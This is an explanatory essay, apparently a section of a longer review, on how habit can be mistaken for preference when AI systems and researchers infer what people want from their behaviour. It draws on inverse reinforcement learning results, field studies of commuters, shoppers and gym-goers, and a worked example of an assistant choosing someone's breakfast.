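The paper also proposes a test for whether a person has two systems. Its method gives the likelihood of the observed actions under either model, so a researcher could check whether the two-system model fits much better than its extra parameters would explain. But the paper reports no results from such a test, so we don't know how often it would detect a second system that wasn't there. The simulations also made learning easier by giving the algorithm plenty of data and the true discount rates.

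Even a reliable test wouldn't detect habit, because System 1 in this model plans ahead and values doughnuts. Unlike a habit, it would stop favouring them as soon as they became disgusting.

### Familiar routines

*Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) deals with a case closer to everyday habit. Someone crossing a city may choose between walking and taking a taxi because both have worked before, and never think of borrowing a friend's bicycle. If she takes the taxi, a learning algorithm that assumes she considered every option might infer that she likes sitting in taxis.

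Cundy and Filan's main example is a taxi driver who knows the way to his workplace, which is just east of where a passenger wants to go. He drives towards work and then doubles back. An algorithm that models him as planning every turn may infer that he likes the streets near his workplace. Their algorithm also allows for the possibility that he may have followed a familiar routine for part of the way. It lists each combination of routines and single turns that could have produced the route, and adds up their probabilities.

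They report that this learner stayed accurate in the taxi example where the standard method failed. It was also much better at predicting the goals of people playing Wikispeedia, a game in which players try to reach one Wikipedia article from another by following links. It kept an advantage even with only rough information about which routines a person had. The main obstacle is computation, because the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of places a routine might lead.

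The driver in this model still chooses between routines by what they are worth to him. The model therefore fits the theory that people choose whole sequences of actions for a reason and then carry them out automatically. It doesn't cover someone who starts the routine when she no longer has a reason to.

### How much a wrong model matters

No model of a person will be exactly right, so several researchers have asked how much error a learner can tolerate. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a learner that assumes noisy-rational choice will identify the best actions if, in every situation, people take the best action more often than any other. This guarantee doesn't cover Ana, because she takes the pastry more often although she prefers fruit.

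A weaker habit would satisfy the condition. If her habit weight were 0.8, she would take the pastry on 45% of mornings, and the learner would correctly infer that she prefers fruit. But it would estimate the strength of her preference as 0.2 instead of 1. If the counter ran out of fruit and walking to the nearest fruit lowered her utility by 0.5, she would be better off going, but the learner would recommend the pastry.

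Skalse and Abate also proved that a learner can be wrong only about how noisy the person's choices are if it is to be guaranteed to rank every possible policy correctly. A learner that assumes people always choose optimally, they found, can't tolerate any error. They also showed that the wrong discount factor removes the guarantee for nearly all models, although researchers often choose that factor somewhat arbitrarily.

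Under these theorems, any mistake counts as a failure, however small. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) therefore examines how large the mistakes can be, and concludes that very mild errors in the model of the person can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic, although they prove a similar negative result for tasks with continuous actions. For any recorded set of actions, they can construct a person whose behaviour is as close as we like to the learner's model but whose reward the learner gets badly wrong. However, this person differs from the model at exactly the recorded actions, and they think such cases are unlikely in practice.

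They also proved that if the probabilities of people's actions change smoothly enough with their rewards, the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. They measured this error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the model predicts the person's choice probabilities exactly and grows as its predictions get worse.

Ana's case follows this pattern. A learner that ignores her habit has a divergence of 0.32, and its estimate of u is off by 1.62. If it included a habit weight of 1.12, which is still too low, the divergence would fall to 0.03 and the estimate would be −0.5, which has the right sign. The divergence and the squared error would both fall by a factor of about ten. Chan and colleagues similarly found that a learner that knew the type of bias but not its exact strength could do better than one that assumed noisy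 rationality.

Hong and colleagues tested their optimistic claim on simulated biases and on recordings of ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash too early. As the learner's model came closer to the players' real behaviour, its estimate of the reward improved steadily. But none of the experiments involved habit, and the learner had to infer only a single number, such as the position of the landing pad, which is much easier than inferring everything a person wants.

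Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues measured error as the ordinary distance between sets of reward parameters. By that measure, a reward function that gives 0.01 to the pastry and 0 to the fruit is very close to one that gives 0 to the pastry and 0.01 to the fruit, although the two imply opposite choices. Rewards of 1 for the pastry and 0 for the fruit are much further from rewards of 100 and 0, yet both favour the pastry. Skalse and Abate also point out that Hong and colleagues assumed a single best-fitting reward function, which rarely exists.

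The positive result is probably a fair guide to simple choices like Ana's, where a better estimate of habit directly improves the estimate of preference. For long sequences of actions, a nearly correct model may not give a nearly correct reward.

### When repetition looks like a bias in learning

Leaving habit out of a model can also distort conclusions about how people learn. Psychologists often fit the cached-value rule to people's choices with two learning rates, one for outcomes that are better than expected and one for outcomes that are worse. Many studies have found that the first rate is higher, as if people learned more from outcomes that confirm they chose well. Kentaro Katahira showed in 2018 that a tendency to repeat choices can produce this result even if people learn equally from both kinds of outcome.

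Suppose a person values two options at 0.5 each. She tries one, and it pays either 1 or 0. Her learning rate is 0.3 after a win or a loss, so her value for that option becomes 0.65 if she wins and 0.35 if she loses. If the log odds of repeating her choice are 5 times the difference in value between that option and the other, they are +0.75 after a win and −0.75 after a loss. A habit that adds 0.5 to the log odds after either outcome changes them to +1.25 and −0.25.

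A model without habit has to attribute all of this to learning. It needs a learning rate of 0.5 to explain the +1.25 after a win, because 5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25, and a rate of only 0.1 to explain the −0.25 after a loss. She seems to learn five times as fast from wins as from losses, but the difference comes from her tendency to repeat her choices.

Adding a repetition term to the model can correct this, but one choice isn't enough, because it would give only two log odds from which to estimate three unknowns, the two learning rates and the habit. Later choices help because the effect of learning depends on how surprising the outcome was, while the effect of repetition doesn't. If a user values an option at 0.9, a loss should lower its value a lot and a win should raise it only slightly, but the habit adds 0.5 in both cases.

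In 2021, Michiyo Sugawara and Katahira fitted a model with both repetition and unequal learning rates to data from their own experiment, and repetition explained people's choices better. They also reanalysed two older datasets that had seemed to show unequal learning, and confirmed it in only one. Stefano Palminteri later reanalysed nine experiments and found that adding a repetition term reduced the apparent bias but usually didn't remove it. Repetition therefore probably explains part of the original finding, but people do seem to learn more from outcomes that confirm their choices.

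### Predicting a habit from sensor data

A habit term can also improve forecasts, though perhaps not by much. In *Theory-Based Habit Modeling for Enhancing Behavior Prediction*, Zhang, van Wissen and colleagues (2021) encouraged people to brush their teeth twice a day and recorded their brushing with motion sensors for about three weeks. They calculated each person's habit strength from the record, using a rule in which it grows with each brushing and otherwise decays, together with an estimate of how easily brushing came to mind. They tried to predict whether the person would miss the next day's target.

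They scored each method by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen missed day as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the larger study, with 79 people, the habit model scored 0.815, compared with 0.792 for a model based mainly on how often the person had brushed so far. In the smaller study, with 40 people, the habit model scored 0.737 and the simpler model scored 0.758. Models based on weekly questionnaires about attitudes and habits did worse than either, at 0.676 and 0.660.

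The habit model also lost accuracy when Zhang and colleagues fitted it to one study and used it to predict the other. The best predictions came from assuming that habit strength decays by 15% to 20% a day, which would halve it in three or four days without brushing. At the rate assumed for Ana, halving would take about ten weeks. A program therefore can't safely assume that one habit changes at the same rate as another.

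These studies don't show whether a habit term helps infer preferences. The researchers had persuaded participants to brush more, so most participants' habits probably matched their intentions.

### Watch time and return visits

Recommender systems select the videos, posts or products people see, and they learn mostly from engagement, such as clicks and watch time. In 2022 Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan modelled users with inconsistent preferences, whose impulses can keep them watching when they would rather stop. Such a user can spend a long time on a platform and get very little from it.

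Suppose each video is worth 0.4 to a user on reflection and takes up time worth 0.5. If there is a 90% chance that she continues after each video, she watches ten on average and is worse off by 1. The platform then finds videos that are more gripping but otherwise the same, and the chance rises to 95%. She now watches 20 on average and is worse off by 2, but an algorithm that uses watch time to measure preference would count the change as a success.

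A user who foresaw this wouldn't open the app at all. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, too, a platform can keep increasing engagement until users suddenly quit. Habit weakens this check on the platform, because a cue such as waiting for a bus can prompt someone to open the app whether or not she expects to get anything from it.

Arpit Agarwal and colleagues proposed in 2024 that platforms should infer utility from whether people come back. In their model, gratifying but worthless content briefly raises the chance of a return visit, whereas useful content has a lasting effect. They tested the method on synthetic data.

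This method has trouble with users who return out of habit, because habits also last. Suppose an impulse's effect halves every day and a habit's effect halves every four and a half weeks, roughly the rate in the phone-use experiment by Allcott and colleagues. Two weeks after a visit, almost none of the impulse's effect remains, but 73% of the habit's does. A method that treats every lasting effect as utility would count the habit's effect as utility too.

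The method could still be useful for comparing different kinds of content. If repetition strengthens habits regardless of the outcome, a good video and a bad one strengthen the habit of opening the app equally. If a platform showed each to randomly chosen users, any lasting difference in how often they returned would then come from something other than that first visit's effect on habit. But if the bad video brought people back more often over the next few days, those extra visits would build a stronger habit, and the comparison would again be misleading.

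### Assistants and old behaviour

Current methods can still treat habit as preference. In *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) use the logarithm of each action's probability as a substitute for reward, as in Rawat and Rust's example. They prove that, if people choose in the noisy-rational way, this substitute correctly measures how much better one policy would be for them than another. They also show how to calculate valid confidence intervals without assuming a simple form for the reward. Applied to Ana's record, the method would again put the pastry ahead by 0.62.

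van der Laan and colleagues also assume that a person's way of choosing stays the same throughout the record, so a choice from last year counts as much as one from yesterday. Suppose an assistant that orders Ana's breakfast has a record of 200 mornings. She took the pastry on 171 of the 180 mornings before she changed her mind, and on 13 of the 20 since. If the assistant pools them all, it estimates u at +2.44.

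Giving less weight to old choices would not solve the problem, because her recent choices also reflect her habit. If the assistant discarded everything before the last 20 mornings, it would remove the influence of her old preference, but its estimate would be +0.62 because of the habit.

An assistant whose model included a habit term would have a reason to keep the old record. The 171 pastries suggest a strong pastry habit, which makes her recent pastries weaker evidence that she still wants them. If the assistant also had the correct κ, 1.62, it would correctly estimate u at −1. But if it applied the same κ to a colleague with an identical record who had no habit and liked pastries, it would wrongly infer that he preferred fruit and start bringing him that instead.

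The assistant's actions can make its mistake harder to correct. If it concludes that Ana wants pastries and orders one every morning, she no longer makes the choice herself, so the assistant can't observe when she would have taken the fruit.

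## Observations and experiments that separate habit from preference

Even if the assistant let Ana choose her own breakfast again at the old counter, it would be slow to learn whether she takes pastries out of habit or because she likes them, since both predict similar behaviour there. It would learn faster by changing a feature of the choice that affects habit and preference differently, or by finding an occasion when a strike, a storm or an office move has already changed one.

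Suppose the assistant is considering two explanations for why Ana took a pastry on 13 of 20 mornings. According to the habit explanation, she mildly prefers fruit (u = −0.5), but her habit adds 1.12 to the log odds of taking a pastry. According to the preference explanation, she has no habit and prefers pastries (u = +0.62). Both predict a pastry on 65% of mornings. The table lists six ways to make their predictions differ.

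| Test | What changes | If she has a habit | If she likes pastries | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the outcome's value | The pastries become stale | She keeps taking them for a time | She soon stops | She may still want them, or not know they are stale |
| Remove the cue | She chooses in an unfamiliar place | She takes more fruit | She still takes pastries | Prices, effort or company may change too, or the habit may follow her |
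| Force a trial of the alternative | The pastries run out for a while | She shifts towards fruit if the interruption is long enough | She goes back to pastries at once | She may learn something new about the fruit |
| Ask for an active choice | She ticks one of two boxes, with neither ticked in advance | She picks fruit more often than at the counter | She picks pastries about as often as before | She may choose differently for tomorrow than for today |
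| Vary the time to decide | She has to hurry on some mornings | She takes more pastries when hurried | She makes more random choices when hurried | Temptation may also act quickly |
| Ask her | Nothing at the counter | She says she prefers fruit | She says she prefers pastries | She may misjudge her reasons or give a respectable answer |

### When a change in value tells us little

When researchers make an outcome less attractive, people may keep responding because they still want it, as some probably did in the snack experiments. The test also depends on how habit and preference combine.

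In the logit model, Ana's habit adds a fixed amount to the log odds. If the pastries get worse by 1 unit, the log odds fall from +0.62 to −0.38 under either explanation, and she takes a pastry on 41% of mornings. A larger drop in quality would also have the same effect under both, so her response can't tell us which is right. The test works only if habit makes her less responsive to value, or if the experimenter knows from another source how much she now wants the pastry. Theories in which habit sometimes takes over from planning imply that she would be less responsive, and the frequent popcorn eaters at the cinema seemed less responsive. But a learner whose model adds habit to preference needs another test.

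In *On How Definitions of Habits Can Complicate Habit Research*, De Houwer (2019) attributes part of the difficulty of identifying habits to how they are defined. If a habit is behaviour that a stimulus causes independently of any goal, researchers have to show that no goal was involved.

### Ana moves office

Now suppose Ana moves to an office with a different counter, a different route to her desk and none of the old cues, so her habit weight there is zero. The habit explanation, with u = −0.5, predicts a pastry on 37.8% of mornings, while the preference explanation still predicts 65.0%. Over the first ten mornings, she takes the pastry 3 times and the fruit 7 times.

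To compare the explanations, we divide the probability of this record under one by its probability under the other:

(0.378 / 0.650)³ × (0.622 / 0.350)⁷ ≈ 0.20 × 56 ≈ 11.

The record is about 11 times as likely if Ana had a habit as if she liked pastries. An assistant that had thought the two explanations equally likely should now put the probability of a habit at about 92%.

Ten mornings of observation can still support the wrong explanation. Under these predictions, 5 or fewer pastries favour habit and 6 or more favour preference. If Ana had the habit, there would be about a 13% chance that she took 6 or more pastries over the ten mornings. If she liked pastries, there would be about a 25% chance that she took 5 or fewer.

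Observing more mornings would reduce these errors, but it wouldn't help if fruit were also easier to reach in the new office. Suppose the fruit is by the door and the pastries are down a corridor, which lowers the log odds of choosing a pastry by 1.12. The preference explanation then predicts log odds of 0.62 − 1.12 = −0.5, or a pastry on 37.8% of mornings. The habit explanation gave the same prediction when the assistant ignored the corridor. If the assistant includes the corridor in both explanations, the habit explanation predicts a pastry on 16.5% of mornings. Pastries on three mornings out of ten would then favour the preference explanation by about 1.5 to 1. Even if the corridor lowered the log odds by only 0.5, the original 11 to 1 in favour of habit would shrink to about 3 to 1.

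The same problem affects the study of students who changed university and much other research on moves. In *Context-sensitivity of behavior in field data*, Buyalskaya, Ho and colleagues (2023) say it is an open question whether moves change behaviour by removing cues or by altering prices and opportunities. In Ana's office, the caterer could help by swapping the two trays every week. If convenience is worth c, the log odds that Ana takes a pastry are u + c when the pastries are by the door and u − c when the fruit is. The average of the two is u, so the assistant could estimate u without knowing c.

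Ana's habit might also survive the move, since she may still hang up her coat at nine and then look for breakfast. *Context Stability in Habit Building Increases Automaticity and Goal Attainment* raises the possibility that very strong habits move to new settings more easily than the recently formed habits it examined. If half of Ana's habit survived, the habit explanation would predict a pastry on about half of mornings, and the same 3 in 10 would favour that explanation by only 5 to 1.

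### A strike on the London Underground

Workers on the London Underground went on strike on 5 and 6 February 2014, closing 171 of its 270 stations for at least part of that time. Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2017), in *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, used the strike to test whether commuters would return to their old routes once they could. In their 2015 working paper, they tracked the travel cards of 18,113 people who used the network every ordinary working morning over four weeks. Before the strike, these commuters made their most common journey about 84% of the time.

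Commuters who had left their usual route during the strike became less likely to take it afterwards, and their rate of using it fell by 5.7 percentage points more than that of other commuters. Larcom and colleagues also looked at 6,946 people who had made the same journey on all ten working days before the strike. A week after the strike ended, the share making a different journey was 5.4 points higher among those who had changed route during it than among those who hadn't. In a summary for a general audience, they say that around one commuter in 20 stuck with a new route.

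The one-in-20 figure depends on whom we count as affected by the strike. It includes everyone who travelled differently on those two days, even people who would have done so anyway and may have been readier to change. Comparing commuters by whether their usual station closed avoids this problem, because they couldn't choose which stations the strike closed. That comparison gives a gap of 2.6 points among the most regular commuters. Larcom and colleagues prefer the larger figure because the station comparison wrongly counts some people as unaffected when the station where they normally changed trains was closed. The true effect may well lie between the two.

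Larcom and colleagues think that commuters changed routes because they had learned something during the strike, although an observer who saw only the new routes might conclude that the strike had broken a habit. The Underground map shows the order of stations but distorts the distances between them, so two stations that look far apart may be a short walk from each other. Commuters generally changed more where the map was more distorted, although this result was statistically significant in only half of the comparisons. People on slower lines also seemed more likely to change. Some commuters seemed to compare their options before settling. One had always travelled to Canary Wharf from Sydenham but started from Elverson Road during the strike, then alternated between the two starting stations before adopting Elverson Road.

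Larcom and colleagues add that two days is too short to form a new habit. That is a good reason to doubt that habit kept people on the new route, but the strike could still have interrupted an old habit. The affected commuters saved about 20 seconds each way on average. According to the working paper, staying with the old route would have been rational only if trying the best alternative for a single day had cost a commuter more than £380, which Larcom and colleagues consider implausible. They conclude that people experiment too little. Habit could also explain why people hadn't found the better route earlier, since a commuter who never thinks about her route will experiment too little. When a strike makes her think about it, she may switch because of what she learns.

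### Learning or a broken habit

A forced trial interrupts the old action and also gives the person experience of another. If Ana eats fruit on a day when the pastries run out and keeps choosing it afterwards, she may have discovered that the caterer now serves ripe mango. Her earlier choice of pastries would then have reflected a preference based on outdated information.

The size of the change can help separate habit from preference, because one trial can teach Ana a lot about the fruit but should barely weaken a habit built over years. With the slow rate assumed earlier (α_H = 0.01), one morning of fruit would lower her chance of taking a pastry the next day by only half a percentage point, so a sudden and lasting switch would suggest that she had learned something about the fruit. But if her habit faded by 15% to 20% a day, as people's toothbrushing habits seemed to, the same morning would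 lower her chance from 65% to between 54% and 57%. A learner that doesn't know how quickly a habit changes therefore can't infer much from the speed of the switch.

A better approach would separate the two effects. The caterer could tell Ana about the mango without taking the pastries away. If she switched, the new information would be enough to explain it. Or the caterer could remove the pastries for a month and offer only fruit she already knows well. She would have little to learn, so a lasting change would be better evidence that her habit had weakened, although she might also have acquired a taste for the fruit.

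### Brand switching after hurricanes

Shoppers who find their usual bottled water sold out also have to try an alternative, but there is probably less to learn about water than about a route across London. In *Identifying State Dependence in Brand Choice*, Levine and Seiler (2022) studied American households' purchases around 14 hurricanes between 2006 and 2017. People stocked up on water as each storm approached. During the following two weeks, the share of brands that were new to a household rose from 20% to 30%. This suggests that many shoppers couldn't find what they usually bought, although Levine and Seiler had no direct record of empty shelves.

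Simulations show why a shortage helps separate habit from preference. In one simulated population, each shopper preferred one of three brands to the others by 1.67 units, and past purchases had no effect. In the second, the preference was only 1 unit, but buying any brand made it 0.67 units more attractive the next time. Shoppers in both populations repeated their last purchase about 65% of the time, so ordinary purchase records couldn't be used to distinguish them. After a shortage forced some shoppers to switch brands, those in the first population returned to normal immediately. In the second, buying the substitute had made it more attractive, and the effect took several weeks to fade.

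Real households behaved like the shoppers with fixed tastes. Levine and Seiler studied 1,430 households that bought water shortly before, during and after a hurricane. The average rate of repeating the previous brand was 66.1% before the storm and 60.0% during it. The first purchase after the storm was the same brand as the last one before it 68.2% of the time. If buying a different brand during the storm had created loyalty to that brand, this figure should have been below 66.1%. The 95% confidence interval allows for a fall of at most about half a percentage point.

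When Levine and Seiler analysed bottled water purchases with a standard model based on price changes, they did find an effect of past purchases, about as large as earlier researchers had found for margarine. They suspect that discounts bias such models, because a shop may also advertise a discounted brand or give it a better position on the shelf, and these advantages can outlast the discount. If so, the same problem weakens the price assumption that Kong and colleagues used to put a lower limit on habit in the supermarket.

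Levine and Seiler tested only whether the last purchase affects the next one. A household that has bought the same water for ten years may have a strong habit that buying a substitute once barely weakens. It would return to its old brand as soon as that brand was available again, and so would a household that preferred the brand. The results are therefore good evidence against quickly formed loyalty to bottled water brands, but they provide little evidence about habits that take years to form.

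### Rental cars that customers didn't choose

Supermarket shoppers usually consume what they choose. If someone buys the same brand again, we can't tell whether choosing it or using it the first time led them to do so. Car rental separates the two because a customer who books a small car sometimes gets a free upgrade to a larger one.

Suppose two rental customers with similar histories book small cars, and one is upgraded to a larger car. If only lasting taste matters, they should be equally likely to book a small car next time. If experience with a car affects later choices, the upgraded customer should be more likely to book a larger one. Sudhir and Yang (2014), in *Exploiting the Choice-Consumption Mismatch*, found that past rentals did affect later ones, but that estimates that don't use upgrades may overstate the effect.

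This effect isn't necessarily a habit in the sense of a cue prompting an action. The upgraded customer still booked a small car, so if repetition alone builds habits, the upgrade should not affect her habit of booking one. If she chooses a larger car next time, she has probably acquired a taste for it or learned what it is like. If she books the small one again, she may have a habit, or she may have enjoyed the larger car but not wanted to pay for it. Rental companies might also give more upgrades to loyal customers, who could differ from others in what they book next.

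### Active and hurried choices

An observer can also change how Ana makes the choice without changing the food. The caterer could ask her to tick one of two boxes on a card. This is an active choice, because nothing happens by default and she can't reach for the usual tray. If her habit depends on the sight of the counter, the card should bring her choices closer to the 38% that her preference alone predicts.

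The caterer should give her the card just before she eats. If she filled it in the day before, a difference between her answer on the card and her choice at the counter could reflect temptation, as when someone eats a doughnut today but orders a smoothie for tomorrow.

Hurrying her should have the opposite effect. If haste doubled the weight of her habit, the log odds would be −0.5 + 2.24 = +1.74, and she would take a pastry 85% of the time. If she had no habit and haste only made her choices noisier, halving the log odds, she would take one 58% of the time. But in the laboratory, the bias towards old responses had largely disappeared within about three seconds, so a queue at the counter might not hurry her enough. A pastry may also tempt her more when she has no time to think about her health.

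### Gyms and hospital wards

Researchers can check how closely behaviour follows cues in thousands of people's lives, even though they can't remove those cues. Buyalskaya, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *What can machine learning teach us about habit formation?*, analysed more than 12 million records of gym attendance and 40 million opportunities for hospital staff to wash their hands. For each person, they trained a program to predict from the context whether she would go to the gym that day or wash her hands at that moment, then tested it on a part of her record not used in training. They tracked how predictable her behaviour was over time and counted a habit as formed when predictability levelled off. This typically took months for the gym and weeks for handwashing.

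The most useful predictors of gym attendance included the number of days since the last visit and the day of the week. Caltech's *No Magic Number for Time It Takes to Form Habits* reports that 69% of gym-goers were more likely to go on the same days each week. In the hospitals, Buyalskaya and colleagues found that the best predictor of handwashing was how often staff had washed their hands on their last shift. Most staff were also less likely to wash on entering a room than on leaving it.

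Predictable behaviour isn't always habitual. Someone who goes to the gym on Mondays because her children have football then is easy to predict, but she would stop going on Mondays if the football moved to Tuesdays. Hospital staff may wash their hands more when leaving a room because they want to protect themselves after touching a patient. Recent gym attendance may predict the next visit only because a person's enthusiasm for exercise comes and goes.

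Buyalskaya and colleagues also excluded some of the people with the strongest routines, because programs of this kind work poorly when someone nearly always does the same thing. They left out gym-goers who attended on more than 90% of days and staff who washed their hands on more than 80% of occasions. They also required at least 365 observations for each gym-goer, which excluded people who gave up early. The estimate of several months may therefore not apply to everyone who joins a gym. The handwashing records began when staff received tracking badges. Buyalskaya told Caltech that some staff may already have had the habit, but that the researchers assumed the badges might make them rebuild it.

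The best evidence that predictability is related to habit comes from an experiment that encouraged people to exercise more. More predictable gym-goers responded less to it, as we would expect if habit had made them less sensitive to rewards. But they may also have responded less because they were already going as often as they wanted. Buyalskaya and colleagues also tested more ordinary changes in reward and found no evidence that people were insensitive to them. A learner can therefore use predictability from context to decide where to look for a habit, but needs other evidence to conclude that the habit conflicts with what someone wants.

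### Asking people about their habits

Ana may be able to say what she wants without being able to explain why she does something else. Mazar and Wood found in studies of helping and coffee drinking that people tend to overlook habit when they explain their behaviour. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* suggests this may be because planning often takes conscious attention, whereas habits often operate without it. People would then notice their plans more readily than their habits and mistake a habit for something they had decided to do. The paper presents this as a question for future research, but if it is right, asking Ana "Why do you take the pastry?" is a poor test of habit. Asking "Which would you rather have?" is better because she can answer without knowing what has been causing her behaviour.

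An interruption sometimes makes people notice a habit. *The Effect of Gymnema Sylvestre on Motivation to Consume Sweet Foods* describes interviews with participants in a trial of a plant that dulls sweet tastes. One participant turned down her usual blueberry muffin at a coffee meeting and realised from her colleagues' surprise how fixed the routine was. Two participants felt that the placebo had helped them break such habits, so the interruption may have mattered more than the plant. These are only a few people's recollections, but they suggest that the best time to ask Ana about her pastries may be after she has missed a few.

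Memory is a further problem. Buyalskaya and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which the correlation between self-reported and actual use of digital media was only 0.38. In *Reflecting on non-reflective action*, participants thought aloud while filling in questionnaires about their habits. About 10% of answers involved some difficulty, and 90% of participants had difficulty at least once. Ten participants struggled to remember what they had done or what had prompted it. One answered "three or four days" for unhealthy snacks after admitting to being unable to count them.

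People may also give answers that make them look good, which psychologists call social desirability bias. In the same research, four people worried that agreeing with statements about habitual drinking would reflect badly on them. Katy Milkman, one of Buyalskaya's co-authors, says in Knowledge at Wharton's *What Machine Learning Reveals About Forming a Healthy Habit* that self-reports are notoriously inaccurate where people may not want to face the truth, as with dieting, smoking or exercise. If Ana likes pastries for breakfast but thinks she ought to eat fruit, she may say that she prefers fruit and call the pastries a bad habit.

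A learner can allow for this without ignoring her answer. Suppose 90% of people who prefer fruit would say so, but 30% of people who prefer pastries would also say "fruit" because it sounds healthier. Ana's answer is then three times as likely if she prefers fruit as it is if she prefers pastries. If only 5% of people who prefer pastries would say "fruit", it is 18 times as likely. An assistant can get closer to the second case by asking in private and giving her answer a consequence, such as bringing her whichever one she chooses.

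### Which test to use

An assistant should begin by considering both habit and preference, and give neither a probability so low that ordinary evidence couldn't make it plausible. It should also leave some probability for other explanations, such as an awkward corridor or friends at the pastry end of the counter. It can then check the existing record for interruptions, such as a holiday or a day when the pastries ran out, since checking the record doesn't affect Ana.

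If the record doesn't help, the assistant should work out what each explanation predicts for each possible test, then choose the least intrusive test for which the predictions clearly differ. With the figures used here, making the pastries worse would spoil her breakfast without separating the explanations, because both predict the same response. The predictions do differ for a new setting (38% against 65%), but few people would move office for a test. Asking her takes a few seconds and separates the explanations about as well, even when 30% of pastry lovers give the healthy answer. If her answer conflicts with her behaviour, the assistant can offer her an active choice for a week or two, changing the position of the options each day.

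How sure the assistant needs to be depends on what it plans to do. After the ten mornings in the new office, there was still about an 8% chance that Ana liked pastries more. Suppose asking her would settle the matter, but the nuisance would count as a loss of 1 unit. If bringing the wrong breakfast means a loss of 2 units for her, the expected loss from guessing is about 0.17, so the assistant might as well bring the fruit and see whether she eats it. If it is about to commit her to a year of fruit deliveries, and a mistake would mean a loss of 200 units, the expected loss is about 17, so it should ask her first.

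## Which preference counts when habit and reflection disagree

Suppose the assistant has asked Ana, watched her in the new office and become sure that she takes pastries on most mornings out of habit but, on reflection, prefers fruit. It still has to decide whether to follow her habit and bring pastries or follow her judgement and bring fruit.

### An argument for discounting habit

The simplest argument for the fruit has two premises and a conclusion.

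1. A habitual choice ignores the present value of its outcome.
2. A choice that ignores the present value of its outcome is not evidence of what is good for the person.
3. So anyone trying to do what is good for her should discount her habitual choices.

The first premise is too strong. In the logit model, with u = −1 and a habit weight of 1.62, Ana takes a pastry on 65% of mornings. If the pastries became so unpleasant that u fell to −5, she would take one on only 3% of mornings. Her record is therefore evidence that she doesn't find pastries disgusting, though not that she prefers them.

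The second premise has a bigger problem. An old letter doesn't change when its writer's wishes do, but it is still good evidence of them if she seldom changes her mind. Habits are similar, because people mostly acquire them by repeatedly choosing what they want. Suppose nine out of ten people with a pastry habit still prefer pastries. An assistant that knew only about Ana's habit should put the odds at 9 to 1 that she prefers pastries. If she then said "fruit", and people who prefer fruit were three times as likely to say so as people who prefer pastries, the odds would still be 3 to 1 in favour of pastries. The assistant should conclude that she prefers fruit only if people who prefer it are more than nine times as likely to say "fruit" as people who prefer pastries.

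The premise still holds in a narrower form. Once the assistant knows what Ana wants now, it learns nothing more from her habit about how much she values each breakfast. The habit may affect her welfare in other ways, since following a routine can save effort and breaking one can be unpleasant. The assistant should count those effects separately instead of treating them as a liking for pastries.

Discounting Ana's pastry choices also doesn't by itself favour the fruit. The assistant needs a reason to trust her reflection, and the obvious one is that she considers what each breakfast is now worth to her, though she may misjudge this. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) describes a disagreement about people who choose one thing in advance and another at the last moment. Some would trust the advance choice, because temptation hasn't yet begun. Others would trust the later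 one, because people may appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them. This second view supports tempted choices more than habitual ones, since Ana can reach for a pastry out of habit without appreciating it at all. But if she regularly enjoys the pastry more than she expected to, the assistant should doubt her reflective preference.

### Setting suspect choices aside

Bernheim and Rangel try to judge welfare from choices without assuming that a true preference lies behind them. In their approach, one option is better for a person than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available. Ana has chosen both the pastry and the fruit, so this criterion doesn't rank them.

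An analyst can better judge what a person wants by setting aside choices she made while misperceiving her options, perhaps through inattention or forgetting a relevant fact. One of Bernheim and Rangel's examples is clearly a habit. American visitors to Britain are sometimes hurt or killed because they look left before stepping into the road, although they know that the traffic comes from the right. Nobody concludes that they want to be run over, and we judge what they want by what they do when they notice the traffic. Bernheim and Rangel treat addiction similarly, arguing that repeated drug use makes part of the brain's system for forecasting rewards malfunction around familiar cues, so choices made away from those cues are a better guide to welfare.

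Whether this helps Ana depends on what she notices at the counter. If she takes a pastry without noticing the fruit, her choice is suspect for the same reason as the pedestrian's. If she sees both, knows what they are and still takes the pastry, she hasn't misperceived anything. Bernheim and Rangel add in a footnote that impairments that prevent people from doing what they want could also be relevant. To set aside a habitual choice made without misperception, an analyst would have to rely on that footnote and would need evidence of the impairment beyond a dislike of the choice.

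Bernheim and Rangel see two problems with simply following the more frequent choice, as the assistant might do with Ana. There are many ways to count choices, and people may choose best under conditions that seldom arise. Ana may have faced the old counter a thousand times and a card with two boxes only five times, but that doesn't make the counter a better place to choose.

They also doubt that she could settle the conflict by choosing which of her choices should count. If the assistant asks her in the evening whether to follow her evening choice or her morning one, she can only answer from her evening point of view. A further choice about whether that answer should count would have the same problem, and so on without end.

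Their criterion protects people well. If Ana's colleague picks pastries at the counter, on the card and in the new office, nobody may decide that fruit is better for him. But the word "never" makes the criterion hard to apply to anyone whose choices are partly random. With u = −1 and no habit, Ana would tick "pastry" on about 27% of cards, and would have about a 4% chance of ticking "fruit" ten times in a row. A single pastry would leave the two options unranked. The assistant could attribute that pastry to unusual hunger, which Bernheim and Rangel would treat as part of what she is choosing between. If it instead attributed the pastry to random error, it would rely on a theory of what she really wants, which they hoped to do without.

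### Preference as a judgement

Hausman, whose criticism of revealed preference came up at the start, does rely on such a theory. He defines a preference as a total comparative evaluation, meaning that a person prefers one option to another if she ranks it higher after thinking about everything she considers relevant to its value. On this definition, Ana has one preference, for fruit, and a habit that sometimes keeps her from acting on it.

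The word "total" matters in the definition. If Ana went to the pastry end of the counter to be with her friends, her total ranking there would favour the pastry, even if she would rather have fruit brought to her desk. The assistant should therefore ask about the breakfast it will deliver and let her decide what is relevant.

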